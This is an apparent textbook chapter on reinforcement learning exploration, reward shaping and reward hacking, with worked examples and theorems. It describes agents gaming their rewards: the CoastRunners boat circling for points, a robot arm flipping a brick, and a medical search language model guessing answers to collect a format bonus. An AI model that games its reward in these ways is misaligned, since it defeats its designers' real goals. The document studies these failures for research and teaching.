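| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore |
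|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |

Go-Explore also trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO found no reward on this task in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with intrinsic motivation, which had about 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

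The games' scoring and the reward functions were the same for all these algorithms, so the earlier ones had been stuck in poor strategies. This is strong evidence that exploration was the obstacle, at least in these games. But the version that produced these results needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, and an agent learning in a live market can't return to an earlier moment and try a different order. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still lists exploration that is safe, stable and efficient at the same time as an open problem for controlling physical systems.

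### The same problem in language models

Since about 2024, researchers have used reinforcement learning heavily to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. This reward is close to ideal for problems with known answers, so it is a good place to look for failures of exploration.

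GRPO, a common algorithm, has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of solutions to the same problem and calculates each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. If every solution is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that this is common. A model with four billion parameters solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

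Qu and colleagues then tried the usual remedies on the hard problems. An entropy bonus made the model's choice of words increasingly random until training broke down, without helping the model solve more problems. Loosening PPO's limit on updates, so that rare successes would count for more, had much the same result. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts did worse than ordinary training, since there were no successes to reward. Mixing in easier problems sped up early progress, but the model then levelled off below what it reached by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this levelling off to the interference that Schaul and colleagues had described.

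Showing the model the opening of a correct solution written by a person, and letting it continue from there, did help. This may be because the model has fewer steps left to get right. In the ten-step task, an agent with *p* = 0.5 completes all ten steps once in 1,024 attempts, but it completes the last five once in 32. The model later solved some of the same problems without the opening, and by the end it had solved about 10 per cent more of the hard training problems than with standard training. On two recent mathematics competitions, it got up to 58 per cent of problems right at the first attempt, against 48 per cent before this training. The method is only useful where someone already has a solution, and the experiments used a small model.

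Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose solutions it already had. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, but its average pass@20 has dropped from nearly 100 to 50. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this happens because training continues on problems the model can already solve, which concentrates probability on the solutions it already favours without enabling it to solve anything new. When they updated the model only on problems it had not yet solved, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its level before training. They also found that ordinary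 training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable.

This narrowing usually comes with a rapid fall in entropy, until the solutions in a group are nearly all alike and give the model little to compare. Sampling more randomly only delays this, according to *STARE* (2026). However, falling entropy isn't proof of a problem. The model may have dropped wrong answers, redundant wordings of the same answer, or a correct method that it would have needed on a harder problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates these cases, which the overall entropy figure combines. To tell which has happened, researchers have to sort the correct solutions by method and check whether pass@k has fallen for large *k*.

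## Where do hand-written rewards go wrong?

When an agent never finds a distant reward, the obvious remedy is to add rewards for getting closer. This often works, as it did for the glider, but the agent then maximises the added rewards as well, and the easiest way to collect them may have little to do with reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. One of their rewards was for moving closer to the goal, with nothing extra for reaching it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, report that the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward without ever reaching the goal. The bicycle gets closer to the goal during part of each lap, so circling yields a net reward as long as the agent loses less by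 moving away than it gains by approaching.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect that aim, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. Completing the course normally can't earn that many points, so the agent was not stuck in a local optimum, and better exploration would not have helped.

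*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the boat as a case of badly designed shaping. The points did work like a shaping reward, but they came with the game, and OpenAI had not added them to help a struggling agent. A designer can therefore introduce this flaw by using a ready-made measure.

In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm turned the red brick over instead of stacking it. If the two bricks are equally tall, the bottom face is equally high either way, so both earn the same reward, and turning the brick over is much easier. A better reward would also require the red brick to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top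 of the blue brick. A designer who pictures only successful stacking can easily leave out these conditions.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent stands on a line, five steps from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode. To help it, the designer pays +1 for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for a step back. The discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every second step:

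$$1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{1}{0.0199}\approx 50.3$$

After discounting, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 4.9 for its five steps and 9.6 for the goal, or 14.5 in total. Looping yields more than three times as much. Even an agent next to the goal does better by turning back, unless the reward for reaching the goal is at least about 49.

With γ = 0.9, the same loop is worth only 5.3, while walking to the goal is worth 10.7. A designer could therefore test this reward with a short-sighted agent, see it behave well, and later create the loophole by raising γ.

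A penalty of 1 for each step back reduces the loop's value to about 0.5, which solves the problem on a line. A larger environment may have thousands of possible loops, and the designer needs a rule that covers all of them.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found such a rule. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. For every step from a state *s* to a state *s′*, the designer then adds this to the reward:

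$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The theorem says that the policies that are optimal with these additions are exactly those that are optimal without them.

To prove it, add up the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps, discounting as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once, equally discounted, with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the two ends remain. If the episode goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the factor γ to the power *T* shrinks the last term to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. For every policy π,

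$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi)=J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_0)\big]$$

Subtracting the same amount from every policy's score leaves their order unchanged.

On the line, with Φ equal to minus the distance, the agent earns an extra 1.04 for the first step towards the goal and loses 0.95 for the step back. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects exactly 5 in extra rewards, and so does an agent that walks straight to the goal. The only difference is the goal's own reward of 10, so the agent should walk to the goal.

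The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ counts the rooms that a game character has passed, and the episode ends when the character dies. If the potential stays at 6 when the character dies, the agent keeps up to 6 points for dying in that room. If the potential at death is zero, the last step removes the whole bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Roughly, if an added reward is not a difference in potential, some pair of routes between the same two states will give different total bonuses, and there is an environment where that difference determines which route is best. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards of this kind, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals instead.

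A designer may have more freedom in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. In Jueng's grid, for example, changing the pit's reward from −10 to +5 isn't a difference in potential, yet the best route from the start still led to the goal. Showing this required calculating the best policy's return, which nobody can do in a large task, whereas a designer who uses potentials doesn't need that calculation.

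The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping keeps the original reward's optimal policies, even when that reward is wrong. Shaping would not have helped the Lego arm, because the reward for the finished task was itself wrong. Adding it to the game's score would not have helped the boat either. The designers would have had to start from a reward for finishing the race and use something like the fraction of the course completed as the potential.

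### Why safe shaping leaves the trap in place

The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping speeds up learning or frees an agent from a local optimum, and the proof suggests that it does neither. If shaping lowers *J* by the same amount for every policy, the slope of *J* doesn't change anywhere. In the ten-step task of the previous section, an agent that begins at *p* = 0.5 faces a slope of −0.8 whatever potential the designer picks, and gradient ascent with exact gradients still teaches it to stop at the first step. Shaping doesn't change the advantages either. An action's advantage is the return after it minus the average return from that state, and shaping lowers both by Φ(*s*).

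Shaping can still help while the agent's estimates are poor. A new critic knows nothing, so a step with zero reward gives it no reason to prefer one state to another. With shaping, that step carries the designer's guess about which state is better. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes this precise for algorithms that, like Q-learning, keep estimates of the return for each action. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose estimates start at Φ instead of zero. Shaping of this kind is therefore a first guess, which experience later corrects. A good guess can save a lot of exploration, while a potential that rises with distance from the goal would send the agent the wrong way until it had learned better. (A later section describes a trading game in which a test of shaping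 failed.)

To remove the trap itself, the designer has to change some policies' scores by more than others', and that can create a loophole. In the ten-step task, suppose the designer pays a bonus *b* for every step on which the agent continues, with γ = 0.99. At *p* = 0.5 the slope becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=-0.82+3.90\,b$$

which is positive for any bonus above 0.211. The agent then learns to finish. This does no harm if each step comes only once. But suppose the agent can also step back at no cost and earn the bonus again. One step from the end, finishing is worth 10 + *b*, while stepping back and forth is worth 49.7*b*, so looping is better once *b* exceeds 0.205. With these numbers, any bonus large enough to free an agent that hasn't yet discovered stepping back also makes looping better than finishing.

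The figures are specific to this example, and a different task might have a wide range of safe bonuses. But a designer who raises the bonus until the agent starts moving has no particular reason to stop within that range.

### How small a payment for the means can be

In the looping examples, the bonus was fairly large compared with the reward for reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for something that is only a means to the goal can be enough to make the agent neglect the goal itself.

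Their example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a reward of *M* and sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. With ε = 1/15 and *M* = 20, a full round takes 17 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step.

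Suppose a designer wants to encourage the agent to reach the intermediate state and sets the reward there to 1.5 instead of −1. Staying there forever now earns 1.5 per step, while a full round earns 21.5 over 17 steps, or 1.26 per step. Staying is therefore the best policy under the written reward, even though it is the worst under the true one. This happens once the intermediate reward exceeds 1.25, a sixteenth of the goal's reward. If ε is 1/100, an intermediate reward of 0.2 is enough, or 1 per cent of the goal's reward.

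Marklund and colleagues describe such mistakes as a blend of reward and value. The value *V*\* of a state measures how much reward the agent can expect to follow from it under the best policy, compared with the long-run average. Up to scale and a constant, the blended reward is

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V^{*}$$

where *r* is the true reward and β is the degree of confusion. In the example with ε = 1/15, a β of about 13 per cent is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the same happens once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

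The problem arises when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeatedly visit a promising state that gives little reward. CoastRunners roughly fits this, because a boat finishes a race once but can hit the same targets many times. However, the proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real tasks.

*V*\* makes an excellent potential. If the designer adds γ*V*\*(*s′*) − *V*\*(*s*) to the reward, the best action in every state earns zero on average and any worse action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Rewarding the agent for moving to a more promising state, and penalising it for moving back, cannot ruin its behaviour, whereas rewarding it for being in a promising state can. However, a designer who knew *V*\* exactly would have little need to train an agent. According to Marklund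 and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that agents did poorly when trained on a reward that only approximated this ideal one.

A reward learned from people's choices can have the same flaw as one written by hand. People comparing two short recordings of an agent often prefer the one that ends in a better position, even if the agent has achieved nothing yet. The standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the recordings. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each recording is a single step and the choices also depend on future prospects, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

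In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games, and the results fit this account. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

### A format bonus for a medical search agent

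Recent language-model agents have the same problem, even with rewards that seem minor. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese by searching the web, often over dozens of steps. One version of the reward added a score for correctness to a smaller score for following a prescribed format, which the model could earn even when its answer was wrong.

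The model learned to produce some answer before it ran out of room for text, even a wrong one, because an answer in the right form earned the bonus. During training, the format score rose steadily while the correctness score went up and down without a clear trend. Lin and colleagues then changed the reward so that format counted only when the answer was correct:

| Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
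| Correct | Right | 1.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Either | 0 |

With this rule, correctness rose steadily and the format improved too. The comparison uses training curves rather than final test scores, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

A hypothetical case shows how a small bonus can have this effect. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, correct formatting earns 0.2, and the model is partway through a hard question. If it keeps searching, it has a 15 per cent chance of finding the right answer in time, and otherwise it runs out of room and earns nothing. If it guesses now, it has a 2 per cent chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 for searching and 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22 for guessing, so the model does better by guessing. If only correct answers can earn the formatting bonus, the expected reward for searching is still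 0.18, but for guessing it falls to 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.024.

Lin and colleagues call the model's behaviour reward hacking, which is only partly right under the formal definitions in the next section. The original reward still ranked the ideal behaviour first, because a model able to answer every question would have earned the most by being correct and well formatted. In this respect the format bonus resembles the +5 pit, a nearby reward that draws the agent away from a better one. But on questions the model could rarely answer, guessing may have been the best policy available to it.

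The training algorithm, GRPO, probably made matters worse. It compares eight answers to each question. On the hardest questions, where all eight were wrong, they got the same score for correctness, so the model could learn only from differences in format.

With the stricter reward, however, the model learns nothing from a question when all eight answers are wrong, because they all earn zero, as with the hard mathematics problems in the previous section. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model on examples of successful searches and then leaving out questions that were too hard or too easy. Making a bonus conditional on success works well when the agent already succeeds some of the time, but it would not help an agent that never reaches the goal, which is the problem a bonus is usually added to solve.

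### How designers can check a reward

Such mistakes also turn up in published rewards. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, for example, ranked a car that crashed above one that stayed parked.

A designer can train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right, but this tests the reward only against the strategies that agent found. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one misses it and stays closer to what the designer intended. A reward that worked with one algorithm can therefore fail with a stronger one.

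Another approach is to check the reward directly, before any agent trains on it. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a measure for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It takes a set of recorded episodes that start in the same state, ranks them once by the written reward and once by the true preferences, and compares the two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties,

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

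A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With a score of 0.2, the rankings agree on 60 per cent of pairs.

The coefficient depends on which episodes are in the set. If a designer had tested the CoastRunners score on recordings of people racing normally, the coefficient might well have been high, because the faster racers may have hit more targets. The test would not have revealed the problem unless the set included a recording of a boat circling in the lagoon. A designer should therefore include strange episodes along with good and mediocre ones, which again requires guessing what an agent might do.

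### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the code for a reward function from a description of the task. Most methods that use them this way then run the code in the environment and revise it based on the resulting behaviour. That may be too expensive or dangerous when the task is to give insulin to a patient or set the rules of a lockdown. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how well a language model writes reward functions without any trials in the environment.

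They used three simulated tasks: choosing pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two possible true rewards, making six objectives in all. In the simplest method, Gemini 3 wrote a reward function in one go. Gemini 3 received either no description of the objective, a realistic description of the kind a careful person might write, or a very detailed one that another language model wrote from the true reward's code.

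The detailed description helped less than one might expect. In the insulin task, where the aim was to minimise health risks, the average coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These differences are well within the margin of error, since each average comes from only three runs. When the objective was simply to maximise the average speed of traffic, the realistic description gave 0.94 and the detailed one 1.00.

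Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking for comparisons instead of a finished formula. In their method, EARS, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Their structured conversation produces a short list of measurable features, such as the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing random values for these features. It might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under milder rules. A person or a language model picks the better outcome, and the program adjusts the weight of each feature to fit the choices so far. For the next comparison, it picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible. The two outcomes differ in at most two features to make them easier to compare. Nobody has to run the environment,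 and some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible.

The table gives the coefficients for four of the six objectives when a language model made the comparisons using the same written description as the direct method.

| Objective | Realistic description: direct | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: direct | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and steady pandemic restrictions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
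| Insulin: lowest health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: highest average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the other two objectives, neither method reached 0.5 with either description. Both objectives required a trade-off, one between infections and restrictions and the other between speed and safe distances. Designers most need help with trade-offs like these, because people may know what matters to them without knowing how much weight to give each thing.

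In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to simulate a person's choices, and EARS again did much better than direct prompting on objectives where direct prompting did badly. The true reward can't score imagined outcomes directly, so they fitted a stand-in. But they fitted it to the same 500 recorded episodes that they later used to compute the coefficients, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The results with written descriptions don't have this problem.

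Neither experiment shows how an agent would behave after training on these rewards. Training in these environments would have taken too many resources, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relied on the coefficient alone. Their 500 episodes came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward. Because those agents were not trained on the rewards that EARS or Gemini produced, the episodes may contain few of the strategies that would exploit flaws in those rewards.

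## When does optimising a wrong reward make things worse?

Training on a wrong reward doesn't always do harm. The simulated glider was rewarded for vertical wind and still learned to gain height, but the boat in CoastRunners, which was rewarded for game points, never finished its race. Theory can explain part of the difference.

The usual starting point is *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally reflect what students know, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without adding to what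 the student knows.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional (the highest scores are partly luck), extremal (the relationship between the measure and the goal fails at extreme values), causal (raising the measure doesn't raise the goal it used to correlate with) and adversarial (someone games the measure). A designer can't use this division to work out how wrong a reward can be before training on it does damage.

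### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the slogan with a definition. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Optimising a wrong reward can make things worse when switching from one policy, π, to another, π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. A pair of policies doesn't count if one reward ranks them equally and the other doesn't. Whether such a pair exists also depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

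Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, so it has eight policies. The table gives the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

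The proxy in the first row leaves out the kitchen but is not hackable, because one omitted room can at most cancel out one included room. Leaving out two rooms makes it hackable. The last two rows use the same proxy, and only a change in how much the owner values the kitchen makes it hackable.

The proxy in the first row is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. A policy of cleaning the attic on a random half of days and doing nothing else earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. Most deep agents choose at random during training, so this case matters more than the eight deterministic policies.

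A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks the right policy first. In the hypothetical case of the medical search model, both rewards ranked a correct, well-formatted answer highest, but the format bonus made guessing score higher than searching, even though searching was more likely to find the right answer. Hackability is therefore broader than misspecification as defined earlier, which requires that the best-scoring policies change.

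### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues show that, if the agent can choose from all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The proof depends on a simple fact about returns. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s* during an episode, on average and with later visits discounted as usual. The return is then

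$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

The policy affects only *F*, which the reward multiplies. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as an arrow pointing where the return rises fastest.

Take a policy that gives every action some probability, so that a small step in any possible direction leads to another valid policy. Ignore any part of the two arrows that no change of policy can affect, scale what is left to length 1, and call the results *u* for the proxy and *v* for the true reward, with an angle ψ between them. Now take a small step in the direction *u* − *v*. The two returns change in proportion to

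$$u\cdot(u-v)=1-\cos\psi \qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot(u-v)=-(1-\cos\psi)$$

The proxy return goes up and the true return goes down unless ψ is zero, in which case the two rewards agree on every comparison.

This connects to the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues because, according to Karwowski and colleagues, the part of the arrow that no policy can affect consists exactly of potential-based shaping rewards. In a given environment, a designer can therefore add such a reward, or multiply the whole reward by a positive number, and keep ψ at zero. Any other change that affects the returns makes the new reward hackable with respect to the old one, unless the new reward gives every policy the same return.

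Excluding bad policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for the set of all policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each set still contains a small region in which the policy can be varied in every direction.

A finite list of policies is different, because the gaps between policies leave room for the proxy and the true reward to disagree slightly. For any true reward, there is some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two. With two policies, a proxy can only rank them the same way as the true reward, rank them the opposite way or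 score them equally. Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that a safe proxy exists. The designer may well write a different one, like the attic-only reward, which is hackable among just eight policies.

The same paper proves that an imperfect simulator will usually rank some pair of policies the wrong way round too, even when the reward is right. The possible damage grows quickly with the agent's horizon. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator misplaces at most 0.1 per cent of the next-state probability for every state and action. With γ = 0.9, the margin by which both environments prefer opposite policies is at most 0.09, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it can reach 9 out of 100.

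### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would be better than washing dishes but would earn less reward. This is not a practical worry, because the robot would have to solve climate change first and then give it up for the dishes. The worrying cases are those where a simple behaviour does well on the true reward early in training, and the robot later finds another that earns more from the proxy but does worse on the true reward.

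The definition also ignores size. If switching policies gains a thousand points of proxy return and loses a hundredth of a point of true return, the proxy is hackable, though no designer would mind. Writers sometimes blur this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the definition as one in which optimising the proxy lowers true performance, but the definition requires only that some pair of policies is out of order. A less strict alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, asks whether optimising the proxy leaves the agent worse than some reference policy. (A later section uses it.)

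The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a deep network that plays from a video-game screen. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies in which the agent can adjust each action's probability in each state separately. The network can't do this because it has far fewer weights than there are possible screens. I don't think this limit on the theorem is very reassuring, though.

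The same reasoning applies to small changes in the weights. Wherever the gradients of the two returns point in different directions, some small update raises one return and lowers the other. It would take a remarkable coincidence for the gradients to align at every setting of the weights.

### Leaving out things that people value

To predict actual harm, a theory has to describe where optimisation leads. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do this for incomplete proxies. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing indefinitely. The person gives a robot a reward that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward.

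Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is the sum of those two, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being and raises the two proxy attributes equally:

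| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system trades a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and everyone gains. Past the halfway point, the diversity lost outweighs each further gain in revenue, and the final state is worse than the initial one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

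They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and score higher. This alone needn't be a disaster, because the lowest value might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

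Without this condition, optimising the wrong reward can be harmless. Suppose two attributes are equally valuable and their sum can't exceed 10. A robot rewarded only for the first can push it to 100 and the second to −90, and the total is still 10. Nothing is lost because every trade is one for one, however extreme. Harm requires the hundredth unit of one thing to be worth less than what is given up of the other to get it, which seems normal for most things people value.

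A designer can therefore check whether the argument applies, by asking if the agent can earn more reward by harming something the reward leaves out. The share-selling agent's reward leaves out the next day's trading, so training favours damaging tomorrow's market if that brings in more cash today. Otherwise the omission may be harmless, as with the robot that could clean the attic without making the kitchen any dirtier.

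Two other premises of the theorems are easier to break. The first is that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising it can guarantee improvement, provided the robot moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. The second is that the robot optimises completely. A system that happened to stall at a proxy score of 10 would have reached the best state in the table.

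### Why the true return can rise first and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall without assuming anything about attributes or resources. In their account, the scarce resource is the agent's time, because the visit counts of any policy add up to a fixed total. An agent that does more of one thing must therefore do less of another.

Suppose a warehouse robot can spend each hour packing carefully, packing hastily or standing idle. Its designer wants parcels to arrive undamaged but rewards the robot for the number of parcels it packs.

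| | Careful | Hasty | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels packed per hour (proxy) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Parcels that arrive undamaged (true) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The robot starts by choosing each action a third of the time. It packs an average of 6 parcels an hour, of which 3.7 arrive undamaged. The proxy rises fastest when the probability of each action changes in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average, which is +2 for careful packing, +4 for hasty packing and −6 for idling. The robot follows this direction until it never idles. It then packs carefully four ninths of the time and hastily five ninths, and 5.2 parcels an hour arrive undamaged.

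At that point the robot can't reduce idling any further, so it can pack more only by replacing careful packing with hasty packing. It ends up packing 10 parcels an hour, but only 3 survive, which is fewer than when it chose at random. Both rewards favour packing over idling, but they rank careful and hasty packing in opposite orders. Training reduces idling first because that increases the reward more.

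The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces (a triangle for the packing robot), whose corners are deterministic policies. If the agent starts inside the solid and the angle ψ between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy at first also raises the true return. When the agent reaches a face, it must turn and follow the part of the proxy's arrow that lies along that face. The new direction may lower the true return, and each later turn brings the same risk. Karwowski and colleagues prove that after each turn the agent gains less proxy return per unit of change in behaviour, so the risk increases as optimisation continues.

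### When to stop

This yields a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that ψ is at most some value. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F_{i+1}-F_i\rVert}<\sin\psi\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in visit counts, and ‖*R*‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing the part that no policy can affect. When the gain per unit is this small, the return under some true reward within the permitted angle would fall.

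For the packing robot, the length is 7.48. The first leg gains the full 7.48 per unit, and the second gains 1.41, or 19 per cent of that. The angle between the two rewards is 49 degrees, with a sine of 0.76, so the rule stops training at the turn between the two legs, when 5.2 parcels an hour arrive safely. The rule would allow the second leg only if the designer knew that the angle was below about 11 degrees.

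That caution can also prevent improvement. If hasty packing were nearly harmless, with 9 of its 10 parcels arriving undamaged, continuing to optimise would raise the true return from 8.6 to 9. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 49 degrees would stop anyway.

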